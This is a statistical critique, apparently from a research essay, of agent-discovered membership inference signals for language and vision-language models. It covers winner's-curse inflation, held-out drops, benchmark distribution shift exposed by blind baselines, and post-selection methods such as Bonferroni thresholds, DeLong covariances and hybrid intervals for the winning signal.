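The main image results have eight comparisons, all on LLaVA. The largest gain was 0.082, on the DALL-E set with the outputs at the image's token positions. The other seven ranged from −0.005 to 0.025. The 0.025 gain disappears if one reverses perplexity, an existing baseline. Perplexity had an AUC of 0.337 in that comparison, which becomes 0.663 when high values count as evidence of membership, the same AUC as the agent's winner.

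Some of the image gains are no larger than the change from re-running a baseline. On LLaVA's outputs for its descriptions of the Flickr photos, the best baseline scored 0.713 in Li and colleagues' original run and 0.707 when Liu and colleagues re-ran it. The agent's winner scored 0.715.

### Five signals on unused data

These are the full results of the held-out experiment.

| Signal | AUC, search → held-out | Accuracy, search → held-out | TPR at 5% FPR, search → held-out |
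|---|---|---|---|
| True-token probability momentum | 0.784 → 0.741 | 0.723 → 0.699 | 0.152 → 0.096 |
| True-token probability consistency | 0.784 → 0.738 | 0.724 → 0.706 | 0.164 → 0.104 |
| Probability curvature sign consistency | 0.792 → 0.735 | 0.751 → 0.694 | 0.133 → 0.082 |
| True-token relative-confidence momentum | 0.792 → 0.735 | 0.733 → 0.703 | 0.182 → 0.170 |
| True-token neighborhood cohesion | 0.773 → 0.663 | 0.727 → 0.628 | 0.176 → 0.096 |

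AUC fell by 0.063 on average. All fifteen scores fell, but this is much weaker evidence than fifteen independent drops would be, because the signals are evaluated on the same items and the three scores for each signal are related.

The low-FPR score fell the most. At a 5% FPR, the five signals caught an average of 16.1% of members on the search half and 11.0% on the held-out half. Guessing would catch about 5%, so the signals lost nearly half of their advantage over guessing. Even the held-out accuracies may be too high, because Liu and colleagues define accuracy at the best threshold and don't say which half they used to choose it. If they used the held-out half, a worthless signal would have an expected accuracy of about 0.54.

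The two signals that tied for the highest AUC on the search half, at 0.792, tied for third on the held-out half. But the top four are within 0.008 of one another on the search half and within 0.006 on the held-out half, and the standard error of each AUC is nearly 0.03, so we can't tell from either half which of the four is best. By the composite score, which the search uses, curvature sign consistency fell from first on the search half (0.714) to fourth on the held-out half (0.657), and relative-confidence momentum rose from a very close second to first.

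The unbiased figure is 0.735, the held-out AUC of the signal that won on the search half. Quoting the highest held-out AUC, 0.741, would mean choosing a winner again, this time on the held-out data.

### Which dataset it was

Liu and colleagues don't name the dataset for this test, but the true-positive rates narrow it down. The five rates from the search are consistent with 165 members, and the held-out rates with 135 if one was rounded twice. The total of 300 members rules out the DALL-E set. Four of the five signal names refer to the "true token", which suggests text data, and only the LLaMA-Adapter results combine AUCs near 0.8 with such low true-positive rates.

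Of the two LLaMA-Adapter text sets, the 64-word set is more likely to be the one used in this search. Liu and colleagues used it for their experiments on the number of rounds and on the score weights, and the winner's AUC on the full data was 0.778, close to the 0.792 in this search. On the 32-word set, the winner's AUC was 0.828.

The difference matters for the comparison with the baselines, whose held-out scores Liu and colleagues did not publish. On the full 64-word set, the best baseline had an AUC of 0.616, or 0.635 if reversing a signal is allowed. The search winner's held-out AUC of 0.735 is higher by 0.119 or 0.100, around three standard errors. But on the 32-word set, perplexity alone, which takes one line of code to compute, reached 0.791. If the held-out scores come from that set, the winner did worse than this baseline. Liu and colleagues write that the held-out scores are "competitive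 with strong static baselines", which could describe either case.

### Is a drop of 0.063 what selection would produce?

For a true AUC near 0.735, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of 0.028 on the search half. The results are for the top five signals, so the prediction should average the five highest errors. For 100 independent signals, that average is 2.02 standard errors, compared with 2.51 for the highest error alone. The table shows the expected average inflation of the top five if all the signals in the search were equally good.

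| Signals in the search | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.5 | Errors correlated at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.048 | 0.034 | 0.022 |
| 100 | 0.057 | 0.041 | 0.026 |
| 200 | 0.065 | 0.046 | 0.029 |

The measured drop is near the top of this range. Judging by their names, several of the signals are similar and probably have strongly correlated errors, so I wouldn't expect selection alone to produce a drop this large on average. But one split is a noisy measurement. If the correlation is 0.8, the average drop has a standard deviation of about 0.037 from one split to another, mostly because one half may contain easier items. The measured drop of 0.063 is then one standard deviation above the predicted 0.026, and only 1.7 standard deviations above zero.

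The data split may have widened the gap a little. In LLaMA-Adapter's text sets, each non-member is GPT-4's answer to the same question about the same image as one of the members. Each half would have 150 members if the split had kept these pairs together, but the halves have 165 and 135, so it must have separated many of them. If a signal happens to give high values to any description of a certain image, and the member is in the search half while its partner is in the held-out half, the signal's AUC rises in the search half and falls in the held-out half. On texts about new images, this effect would average out.

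### A moderate drop, or most of the gain?

Liu and colleagues describe the result as "only a moderate performance drop", and conclude that the signals capture transferable traces of memorisation. As a statement about whether the signals work on new items from the same benchmark, this is fair. The five signals kept 78% of their average lead over guessing, and the winner's held-out AUC is about seven standard errors above 0.5. Selection among worthless signals can't produce that. (Whether the signals detect memorisation is another matter, which Liu and colleagues address with a separate test on the open model OLMo.)

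The drop looks much larger when compared with the gains over the baselines. The main experiments used about twice as many items as the search half, which should shrink the inflation by a factor of $\sqrt2$, from 0.063 to about 0.044. Ten of the fourteen gains on text and images are smaller than 0.044. The four larger gains are the two on MiniGPT-4, the one on LLaMA-Adapter's 64-word texts and the one on DALL-E images.

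Subtracting 0.044 from every gain would overcorrect, however. The best baseline is the highest of up to 21 scores on the same items, so luck inflates it somewhat too, and AUCs near 0.99 can vary much less by chance. The gains of 0.162 and 0.122 would remain after any plausible correction for selection. The gains of 0.046 and 0.037 could shrink to almost nothing, and most of the image results are not good evidence that the agent improved on the baselines.

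### Why the best score rises with every round

Liu and colleagues also ran a 20-round search on LLaMA-Adapter's 64-word texts and plotted the best AUC, accuracy and true-positive rate. The scores rose quickly in the first five rounds, peaked around the fifteenth and then levelled off. They take this as a sign that the feedback helps the agent find better signals.

A search that learns nothing can produce the same shape, because the best score so far cannot fall and each round adds chances for a lucky score. Suppose an agent writes five signals per round, every signal has a true AUC of 0.72, and the errors are independent. With 300 members and 300 non-members, the standard error is 0.021, and the expected best AUC after $t$ rounds is $0.72+0.021\,\kappa_{5t}$.

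| Rounds completed | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best AUC | 0.744 | 0.761 | 0.767 | 0.770 | 0.772 |

More than half of the rise comes in the first five rounds and almost none comes after the fifteenth, even though no signal is better than any other.

The curve can also rise because the search finds better signals by drawing more of them from the same distribution, without getting better at writing them. If the true AUCs in this example varied with a standard deviation of 0.05, the expected best score would rise by 0.073 between the first round and the twentieth, and about 0.062 of that would be real improvement.

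The simplest baseline in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best one. With a budget of $20 per problem, it matched or beat the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems, whose scores have no sampling noise. It also won on eight of ten optimisation tasks when each method could write 50 programs.

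Gideoni and colleagues found a problem closer to the winner's curse when the programs were scaffolds, sequences of language-model calls for answering questions from the AIME mathematics competition. Scaffolds chosen on the 2024 questions lost more than 10% in accuracy on the 2025 questions, while simple majority voting lost about 5%. The chosen scaffolds also did worse when they were run again on the 2024 questions, so even if the 2025 questions are harder, that can't explain the whole drop. To reduce this problem, they re-score the top 20% of candidates with more repetitions before picking one.

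*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) found that winning programs had short ancestries, so most of each run's budget went to branches that contributed nothing to the winner. A rising curve therefore doesn't mean that each round built on the one before.

The evidence that NUS AutoMIA's feedback helps is better. Without the guidance agent, the best AUC fell from 0.828 to 0.709 on the 32-word texts and from 0.787 to 0.654 on the 64-word texts. (The main results give 0.778 instead of 0.787 for the 64-word texts, with the same accuracy and true-positive rate, so one of the two figures is probably a typing error.) Both versions chose their winners on the search data, so both versions' scores are inflated, but the differences are too large for selection alone to explain easily. However, as with the Emory ablations, each version has only one result.

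A held-out set would make the curve informative. After the search ends, one can take the signal that led after each round and score it on the held-out items. Luck on the search set would not raise the resulting curve, and the gap between it and the original curve would show how the inflation grew.

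## Gains that survive because the benchmark is flawed

Testing a signal on a held-out set removes the luck of the search from its score, but not the effect of differences between members and non-members that are unrelated to training. WikiMIA, a popular benchmark, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events from 2023 onward. A signal that returned the negative of the latest year mentioned in a page would separate the two groups well. A random split puts old members and new non-members in both halves, so this signal would do about as well on the held-out half as on the search half. It would also get the same score for a model that had never seen any of the pages.

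A high AUC means only that members tend to get higher signals than non-members. The signal may be responding to traces of training, or to differences in date, source or style between the two groups. An auditor would ideally compare a model that trained on an item with one that didn't, but splitting the labelled items can't provide that comparison, however it is done.

AUC measures how well a signal separates members from non-members, whether the signal detects memorisation or a difference in dates. If training leaves only faint traces and the two groups differ a lot, a search that ranks signals by AUC will probably find the difference between the groups.

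### Classifiers that never query a model

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, measured how well such differences alone reveal membership. They built blind baselines, classifiers that guess membership from the items alone, for eight published benchmarks. The blind baseline beat the best published attack on all eight, even though the attacks could query the model. Six of the results are below.

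| Benchmark | Score | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal ArXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| ArXiv, one month against the next | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg books | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

The methods were crude. On WikiMIA, checking whether the latest date in a text fell before 2023 identified 52.3% of members, and a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order, identified nearly all of them. On the Gutenberg books, one clue to membership was that web links in the preface ended in ".htm" for books added earlier and ".html" for books added later. Even without the formatting, the blind baseline identified 16.6% of members at 1% FPR.

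LAION-MI is a more worrying case because its builders had tried to prevent this. They filtered the non-member images by the same quality score as the members, translated the non-members' captions into English, and kept a subset that a classifier could not, on average, easily separate from the members. But the translation model never produces a non-breaking space, so a caption containing one must belong to a member. Only 0.3% of members have such a caption, so this flaw hardly changes the AUC. A few such oddities can still dominate the TPR at 1% FPR, because it depends on the most extreme items.

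Das and colleagues trained their classifiers on part of the data, usually 80%, and scored them on the rest, so all of these classifiers passed a held-out test without querying a model. For BookMIA, Das and colleagues also ran a test that kept each author's books on one side of the split. The AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.803, so the classifier had relied partly on recognising authors, but it kept most of its advantage over random guessing.

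Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, found the same problem at about the same time with a bag-of-words classifier on six datasets that more than ten papers had used. They say it arises because researchers can't afford to train a large model just to run a randomised experiment, and instead collect likely members and non-members after a model is released. They also warn that the filtering of MIMIR's non-members may have made them differ from the members.

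### Emory's image signals lose to a blind classifier

Tran and colleagues include a blind baseline for their image experiments. It is a classifier trained on features from DINOv2, a general image model unrelated to the target. All the AUCs below come from the held-out half.

| Images | Human signal, image logits | AutoMIA, image logits | Human signal, text logits | AutoMIA, text logits | Blind baseline |
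|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E | 0.594 | 0.752 | 0.605 | 0.705 | 0.796 |
| Flickr | 0.590 | 0.770 | 0.736 | 0.719 | 0.944 |

On the image logits, AutoMIA beat the human signal by 0.158 and 0.180, about as much as its best gain on text. These gains are far too large to be luck on the held-out half. But a blind baseline, a classifier that never queried the target, did better on both datasets. The true-positive rates imply that the test halves had 148 members for DALL-E and 159 for Flickr. At those sizes, the baseline's lead is 1.1 standard errors on DALL-E, even treating the errors as independent, and 5.8 on Flickr.

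At 1% FPR on Flickr, the blind baseline caught 67.9% of members, while the best image signal caught 4.4%. The discovered signal beat the blind baseline only at 5% FPR on DALL-E, where it caught 45 of the 148 members and the baseline caught 37. That difference could easily be noise.

A signal can reach scores like these without detecting membership at all. Suppose that the blind classifier's output follows a normal distribution in each group, with equal spread, and has an AUC of $A_B$. Now take a signal that is a noisy copy of this output, with correlation $r$ within each group and no other information about membership. Its AUC is

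$$A_f=\Phi\big(r\,\Phi^{-1}(A_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. On Flickr, a correlation of 0.46 is enough to produce the signal's 0.770. On DALL-E, it takes 0.82 to produce 0.752. A vision-language model's outputs depend on the image, so some correlation is nearly unavoidable when the non-members are generated images or newer photos.

A signal that loses to a blind baseline may still contain information about membership. Tran and colleagues reasonably call the scores a possible "joint effect" of the shift and memorisation. One could test for memorisation by adding the signal to the blind classifier and checking whether held-out predictions improve, though a better blind classifier might make the same improvement without the signal. Without such a test, the benchmark can't rank signals by how well they detect membership. The human signal may lead on the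 Flickr text logits only because it responds more to the age of the photos.

NUS AutoMIA used the same two image benchmarks, and its highest AUCs on them, 0.787 and 0.734, are also below the blind baselines. Its larger gains on a text benchmark have a similar weakness, because GPT-4 wrote all the non-members. Bag-of-words classifiers have reached AUCs of 0.849 on that benchmark's 32-word texts and 0.955 on its 64-word texts.

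### The mismatch signal: text or model?

Emory's text experiments have no blind baseline, but some of the discovered signals come close to being one. The clearest case is the mismatch signal from OPT's ArXiv search, which is higher when the model fails to reproduce rare words. When nothing matches, it reduces to the ending's length times its number of different words.

The rest of the procedure keeps the signal near that value. It discards the 30% of continuations that are furthest from the real ending, scores the rest for mismatch, and returns the highest score, so a single remaining continuation with few matches is enough to produce a high value. A word also counts as a match only if it appears at the same position in both texts, so one extra word at the start of an otherwise perfect continuation removes nearly all the matches.

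An ending of 60 words, 45 of them distinct, has a signal of $60\times45=2{,}700$ if there are no matches. If every retained continuation matches three occurrences of a word that appears four times in the ending, each match subtracts $60/4=15$, and the signal falls by 45, or less than 2%. An unmatched ending of 90 words, 65 of them distinct, scores 5,850. If the model has memorised the 60-word ending and every retained continuation reproduces it exactly, the signal is zero, the lowest possible value, so the formula would rank this text as the least likely member.

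So the signal almost certainly measures the text. A direct check would pair each text with continuations the model wrote for a different text, then recompute the AUC. If the AUC hardly changes, the model's response to the text contributes almost nothing. This check needs only the stored continuations and would work for every other discovered signal too.

Using OPT as a target provides another check, apparently by accident. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) explain in *OPT* that they left out parts of the Pile, including ArXiv, GitHub and PubMed, because they made training less stable or seemed unsuitable. OPT is therefore close to a control, since the texts and labels are the same but the model mostly didn't train on either the texts labeled as members or those labeled as non-members.

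| Texts | Human signal, Pythia | Human signal, OPT | AutoMIA, Pythia | AutoMIA, OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv | 0.547 | 0.542 | 0.730 | 0.713 |
| GitHub | 0.664 | 0.620 | 0.750 | 0.652 |
| PubMed | 0.689 | 0.676 | 0.729 | 0.729 |

(The 0.713 comes from the main results. The same paper's ablations give 0.703.)

If the signals detected training, the AUCs for OPT should be close to 0.5. On ArXiv they are nearly as high as Pythia's, and on PubMed the discovered signals have the same AUC on both models. Most of the measured performance on these two datasets seems to come from the texts. GitHub is the best candidate for real detection. The signal found on Pythia has an AUC there that is 0.057 lower on OPT than on Pythia, but this difference is only 1.3 standard errors if the errors are independent and 1.8 if their correlation is 0.5.

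The comparison is imperfect because the two models differ in size and each search produced its own signal. OPT did train on the Pile's Hacker News and mathematics texts, so an experimenter could run one fixed signal on OPT and compare its AUC on those texts with its AUC on ArXiv and PubMed. This test would still mix different kinds of text, so it would need Pythia's results on all of them as a reference.

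### A margin of 0.007 on OLMo

Liu and colleagues knew about shifted benchmarks and designed a test to reduce the shift. They targeted OLMo-3-Instruct-7B-SFT, an open model with public training data. They drew 500 members from the training mix and 500 non-members from the larger pool that the mix came from, kept all the texts to a length of 64, and checked samples for differences in date or style.

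The best discovered signal had an AUC of 0.723, compared with 0.716 for the best baseline, which measures how spread out the model's predictions are across the possible next tokens. At 5% FPR, the discovered signal identified 120 members and the baseline 108. Liu and colleagues conclude that the discovered signals "consistently outperform prior baselines" and detect genuine memorisation.

Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of 0.016 for each AUC. The standard error of the margin depends on how strongly the two signals' errors are correlated.

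| Correlation of the errors | Standard error of the margin | Margin in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.023 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.010 | 0.7 |
| 0.95 | 0.005 | 1.4 |

The margin would reach two standard errors only if the correlation were about 0.98, which would make the two signals nearly the same.

Even this calculation is generous, because it assumes that nobody chose the winner using these items. The scores must cover all 500 members, because true-positive rates such as 0.138 (69 out of 500) are impossible with 250. Liu and colleagues describe no other OLMo data on which the agent could have searched, and they mention a held-out split only for a different experiment, so the agent probably searched on the same 1,000 items. Even if it brought signals from earlier searches instead, "best" still seems to mean the highest score on these items among at least five signals.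 With five equally good signals and errors correlated at 0.8, the highest score would be too high by 0.008 on average, which is more than the whole margin. The top five averaged an AUC of 0.716, the same as the best baseline.

The baselines' high scores still need explaining. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, reached 0.687. All the attacks did poorly when Hallinan and colleagues tested them on older OLMo models, using 900 members and 900 non-members, with the non-members taken from an evaluation suite that the developers had deliberately kept out of training. The newer model may have memorised more, but the way its developers chose the training data could also explain the difference.

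According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers trained small models to find good proportions of each source and topic, and for web text they repeated higher-quality documents more often, so the training mix is not a random sample of the pool. Documents left out of the mix are more likely to come from less favoured topics and to be of lower quality, and both affect how well any language model predicts them. Repetition also makes memorisation more likely, and a random draw from the mix would pick repeated documents more often, so some of the 0.687 may come from memorisation. Reading samples by eye is unlikely to settle this, since it would not have revealed LAION-MI's non-breaking spaces. A bag-of-words classifier on the same 1,000 texts would at least show how well the words alone distinguish members from non-members, but Liu and colleagues report no blind baseline for this test.

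### New items with an old problem: WikiMIA-24

Tran and colleagues took signals designed on MIMIR and scored them on WikiMIA-24, a newer version of WikiMIA. This is a stronger test of selection than a held-out half, because the items come from a different benchmark. They compared the discovered signals with the human word-sequence signal and with a classifier trained on its features.

| Text length | Human signal, AUC / TPR at 5% FPR | Trained classifier, AUC / TPR at 5% FPR | AutoMIA, AUC / TPR at 5% FPR |
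|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.557 / 8.5% | 0.589 / 4.8% | 0.574 / 11.1% |
| 128 | 0.525 / 6.1% | 0.537 / 4.3% | 0.620 / 20.3% |
| 256 | 0.630 / 11.4% | 0.565 / 4.1% | 0.666 / 11.4% |

AutoMIA had a higher AUC than the human signal at all three lengths, though only the gain at length 128 is large. The fixed lengths strengthen this result, since a signal that measured only length would score about 0.5. The results are good evidence that AutoMIA's signals detect something that isn't specific to the texts they were designed on.

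It is much less clear whether that something is membership. On one WikiMIA-24 split, a bag-of-words classifier reached an AUC of 0.999 without querying any model. With a shift that large, the earlier formula implies that a signal with a correlation of only 0.10 with the blind classifier's output would have an AUC of 0.620, and a correlation of 0.14 would produce 0.666. Newer pages may be harder for an older model to continue because they contain names and events from after its training. A signal based on the model's continuations would reflect that difference even if the model had memorised none of the older pages.

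### What a clean test needs

The most important requirement is that members are chosen at random. Das and colleagues recommend the Pile's official test set and DataComp-LM, whose developers drew random pools of web text and trained models of up to 6.9 billion parameters on them. Most of those models were trained on a filtered version of a pool, so the evaluator has to apply the same filter to the non-members.

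Meeus and colleagues also suggest inserting unique random sequences into the training data, or fine-tuning a model on a random part of a smaller dataset. Random sequences are unlike ordinary text, and fine-tuning may leave stronger traces than pre-training, so neither method fully shows how well an attack works on books or papers in a large training set. But fine-tuning takes little enough compute to allow a useful control. An evaluator can divide the items at random into halves A and B, then fine-tune one copy of the model on A and another on B. Every item is then a member for one copy and a non-member for the other. If a signal depends only on the text and its AUC on the first copy is $a$, its AUC on the second must be $1-a$, since the labels have swapped. The average is exactly 0.5, however different the two halves are.

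Most evaluators will have only one model, and for them a blind baseline is essential. Its AUC should be near 0.5, and the evaluator should publish the standard error. With 500 members and 500 non-members, the standard error is 0.018, so a blind AUC of 0.53 is compatible with both no shift and a shift several times larger than the OLMo margin. A weak classifier may also miss differences that an agent would find in a hundred attempts. A fairer comparison would give the same agent the same number of attempts using the items without the model's outputs, then score its best blind classifier and its best attack on the held-out set. LAION-MI suggests comparing their true-positive rates at low FPR as well as their AUCs.

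The final score must come from fresh items, chosen by the same random process as the search items, with passages from the same book or author kept together. This removes the winner's curse but supports a claim about only one model. Claiming that a signal detects membership in general also requires fixing the signal in advance and testing it on a model not used in the search. The labels must be correct for that model, which rules out tests like the one that moved a GitHub signal from Pythia to OPT.

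Someone who wants to accuse a developer of using a specific item needs still more. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) re-tested a leading attack on smaller classification models, setting its thresholds without the target's labels and assuming that at most 10% of the candidate items were members. Accusations became much less reliable. The OLMo scores show why the share of members matters. If a signal catches 24% of members at 5% FPR, 83% of the accusations based on it are correct when half the items are members, but only 35% when a tenth are members. In the LiRA paper, repeating the training with different random seeds often changed which items the attack flagged at very low FPRs, although its overall ranking of the items was more stable.

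## Correcting for the choice when the list of signals is fixed

A held-out set removes the winner's curse from a reported score, but it leaves fewer labelled items for choosing the signal. Post-selection inference, the branch of statistics that deals with estimates for something chosen using the data, offers ways to use every item both to choose the signal and to estimate its score. Its standard methods need a fixed list of candidate signals, chosen before any of them is scored on those items.

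Suppose a researcher writes down 100 signals and then scores them all on the same 250 members and 250 non-members. Suppose also that a random draw decided which items went into the training data, so the two groups don't differ in date or style. If none of the signals works, each measured AUC has a standard error of 0.026, as in the earlier example, and the highest of the 100 averages 0.565 when the errors are independent.

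### How high the best AUC must be

The simplest correction is Bonferroni's. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If each of 100 worthless signals has a 0.05% chance of passing a test, the chance that any of them passes is at most 5%. A normal variable exceeds its mean by 3.29 standard errors 0.05% of the time, so the threshold is

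$$0.5+3.29\times0.0258=0.585.$$

A researcher who had tested only one signal would need 0.543.

Bonferroni's threshold is valid however the errors are correlated, but it is stricter than necessary when they are positively correlated. Worthless signals then tend to pass together, so the chance that at least one passes is well below the sum. The exact threshold is the value that the highest AUC exceeds 5% of the time. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, it is $0.5+0.0258\,c$, where $c$ solves

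$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\Phi\!\left(\frac{c-\sqrt{\rho}\,x}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)^{100}\phi(x)\,dx=0.95,$$

with $\phi$ the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its distribution function.

| Correlation of the errors | Average AUC of the best worthless signal | 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.565 | 0.585 |
| 0.5 | 0.546 | 0.579 |
| 0.8 | 0.529 | 0.568 |
| 0.95 | 0.514 | 0.556 |

With independent errors, the Bonferroni threshold is barely higher than necessary. At a correlation of 0.8, it is 0.017 too high. As the correlation rises, the necessary threshold falls more slowly than the average because the error shared by all the signals remains.

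In a real list, the correlation will differ between pairs of signals, but the researcher can get the threshold without knowing any of the correlations. The researcher takes the table of 500 items by 100 signals, shuffles the membership labels, recomputes all 100 AUCs and records the highest. Shuffling breaks any link between the signals and membership but keeps the links among the signals. After 10,000 shuffles, the 95th percentile of the recorded values is the threshold. This takes no further queries to the model.

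The same shuffles work for the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, where the normal approximation is poor. At 1% FPR, a signal tested alone would need to identify 9 of the 250 members (3.6%) to be significant at the 5% level, while the best of 100 independent signals would need to identify 17 (6.8%).

### Getting the correlation from the items

Shuffling tests whether any signal separates members from non-members, but it can't test whether the winner beats an existing signal that works, because shuffled labels make both signals uninformative. That comparison requires the covariance of the measured AUCs. In 1988, Elizabeth DeLong, David DeLong and Daniel Clarke-Pearson published the usual method for estimating it.

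Their method gives every item a score for its part in the AUC. For member $i$, let $V_k(i)$ be the share of non-members that get a lower value than $i$ on signal $k$. For non-member $j$, let $W_k(j)$ be the share of members that get a higher value than $j$. Ties count half. The average of the $V_k(i)$ is the AUC, and so is the average of the $W_k(j)$. The covariance of the AUCs of signals $k$ and $l$ is then

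$$\widehat{\mathrm{Cov}}(\hat A_k,\hat A_l)=\frac{S^{M}_{kl}}{n_M}+\frac{S^{N}_{kl}}{n_N},$$

where $S^{M}_{kl}$ is the sample covariance of $V_k(i)$ and $V_l(i)$ over the members, and $S^{N}_{kl}$ is the sample covariance of $W_k(j)$ and $W_l(j)$ over the non-members.

For a worthless signal, a member is equally likely to rank anywhere among the non-members, so $V_k(i)$ is roughly uniform between 0 and 1 and has a variance of 1/12. The formula gives $\sqrt{2/(12\times250)}=0.026$, the same standard error as before. It also gives the covariances, which show how strongly the errors of any two signals are correlated. Anyone with the per-item values from the Emory or NUS experiments could use the formula to replace the assumed correlations of 0, 0.5 and 0.8 with measured ones.

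As with the Emory gains, the certainty of a gain over a baseline depends on how correlated the errors in the two AUCs are. If the baseline has an AUC of 0.60 and the new signal has 0.65, the gain is 1.4 standard errors above zero when the errors are independent. At a correlation of 0.8, the gain's standard error falls to 0.016, which puts the gain 3.2 standard errors above zero. Checking whether the two AUCs' separate intervals overlap ignores this correlation and can miss a real improvement.

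But the new signal was the best of 100, so a gain of 3.2 standard errors is weaker evidence than it would be for a signal chosen in advance. Suppose that all 100 signals are exactly as good as the baseline and every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8. The best signal will then beat the baseline by 0.028 on average. Every gain is measured against the same baseline score, so the errors of any two gains have a correlation of 0.5. With that correlation, the 5% threshold for the largest gain is 3.05 standard errors, or 0.049. The Bonferroni threshold, which ignores the correlation, is 0.052. The measured gain of 0.05 is therefore significant only if the researcher accounts for the correlation.

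DeLong's formula relies on a normal approximation, which can be poor in small samples. *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance* (Rink and Brannath, 2022) tested lower confidence bounds for AUCs on evaluation sets of 100 and 150 items. The bounds based on DeLong's method were above the true AUC more often than they should have been. This should be a smaller problem with 500 items, except for AUCs close to 1.

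### An interval for the signal that won

Passing a threshold shows that the winner is better than guessing or a baseline, but not by how much. Suppose the winner among 100 signals has a measured AUC of 0.62, with a standard error of 0.025. The ordinary 95% interval runs from 0.571 to 0.669, but it does not account for choosing the winner from 100 signals.

The most general correction is to use simultaneous intervals, which are wide enough that, 95% of the time, all of them contain their true values at once. The interval for the chosen signal is then valid, whichever signal the researcher picks. In *Valid post-selection inference* (2013), Berk, Brown and colleagues developed this approach for regression, where researchers routinely use the data to choose which variables to include and then report intervals as though they had chosen in advance. For 100 signals with independent errors, each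 interval extends 3.47 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.96, so the interval for the winner is 0.533 to 0.707.

This protection holds even if the researcher picks a signal for its simplicity, or after looking at plots. Berk and colleagues designed it for such informal choices, because few analysts follow a selection rule they could write down. The drawback is that the interval is just as wide when one signal is far ahead as when ten are nearly tied.

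Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, use the scores of the losers to do better. Their target is the true value of the option that won, even if another option on the list is really better. With independent errors, a signal wins only if its measured AUC is above the runner-up's, $L$. If the winner's true AUC is $\mu$ and its measured AUC is $x$, the chance of a measurement at least that high, given that the signal won, is

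$$\frac{1-\Phi\big((x-\mu)/\sigma\big)}{1-\Phi\big((L-\mu)/\sigma\big)}.$$

The corrected estimate is the value of $\mu$ that makes this chance one half, and it is equally likely to be too high or too low. The values that make the chance 2.5% and 97.5% are the ends of a 95% interval. This is a conditional interval, because its guarantee applies to the cases in which this signal wins.

| | Runner-up at 0.56 | Runner-up at 0.61 |
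|---|---|---|
| Corrected estimate | 0.620 | 0.584 |
| Ordinary interval | 0.571 to 0.669 | 0.571 to 0.669 |
| Simultaneous interval | 0.533 to 0.707 | 0.533 to 0.707 |
| Conditional interval | 0.566 to 0.669 | 0.387 to 0.664 |
| Hybrid interval | 0.564 to 0.670 | 0.519 to 0.665 |

The correction changes almost nothing when the runner-up is far behind, but when the runner-up is close, the estimate falls to 0.584 and the conditional interval reaches down to 0.387. Almost any much worse signal that won by luck would be expected to measure just above the cut-off, so a measurement there barely rules out low values. *Valuing Winners* notes that such intervals can even be infinitely long. Near-ties are normal in a long list. Among 100 equally good signals with independent errors, the average gap between first and second place is about 0.36 standard errors, which here is 0.009.

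Andrews and colleagues recommend the hybrid interval in the last row as the default. It starts from a simultaneous interval at 99.5% instead of 95%, then repeats the conditional calculation assuming that the true value lies inside that interval. The result can never be longer than the starting interval, which prevents the very long intervals that the conditional method can produce. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) compared the hybrid in simulations with a newer kind of simultaneous interval that concentrates on plausible winners, and the hybrid was narrower on average in every setting.

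Correlated errors make the problem easier. If every pair has correlation $\rho$ and the same standard error, the general formula in *Inference on Winners* moves the cut-off from $L$ down to

$$x-\frac{x-L}{1-\rho}.$$

At a correlation of 0.8, a lead of 0.01 therefore counts as a lead of 0.05. The corrected estimate for the close race rises from 0.584 to 0.619, and the conditional interval becomes 0.561 to 0.669. Most of the noise affects both signals alike and can't have decided the race, so even a small lead is hard to get by luck. (A lead of 0.01 is also rarer in this case. If the signals are equally good, the average lead is about 0.004.)

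*Inference on Winners* gives one real example where correcting for the choice changes almost nothing and one where it changes a lot. The first is JOBSTART, a job-training experiment in the 1980s with 13 sites, one of which, in San Jose, raised participants' earnings by more than $6,500 over two years. When the US government tried the programme at 12 new sites, earnings fell by an estimated $1,135. San Jose was so far ahead of the other original sites that the correction changes its estimate by at most $3, which means the disappointing replication must have had a cause other than the winner's curse. The second example selects neighbourhoods in 50 US regions by children's estimated income in adulthood. The hybrid method lowers the average estimated advantage of the chosen neighbourhoods from 12.25 percentile points to 10.27 and widens the average interval from 1.13 points to 3.58. The conditional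 method lowers the advantage to 8.19 points and widens the interval to 21.46.

### Which guarantee, and for which choice

The hybrid method gives a weaker guarantee than the conditional method. Its intervals contain the winner's true value 95% of the time on average across all the signals that might have won, but not necessarily in the cases where one particular signal wins. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) explains the difference with a drug trial. Someone who picked drug A because it won and wants to know how well it works needs the conditional guarantee. The average guarantee may be enough for someone who asks whether the winning treatment's effect has changed, whichever treatment that is. Similarly, an auditor who plans to use one discovered signal in a dispute has a reason to ask for the conditional interval, while a researcher who wants to know how trustworthy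 such reports are in general can use the hybrid.

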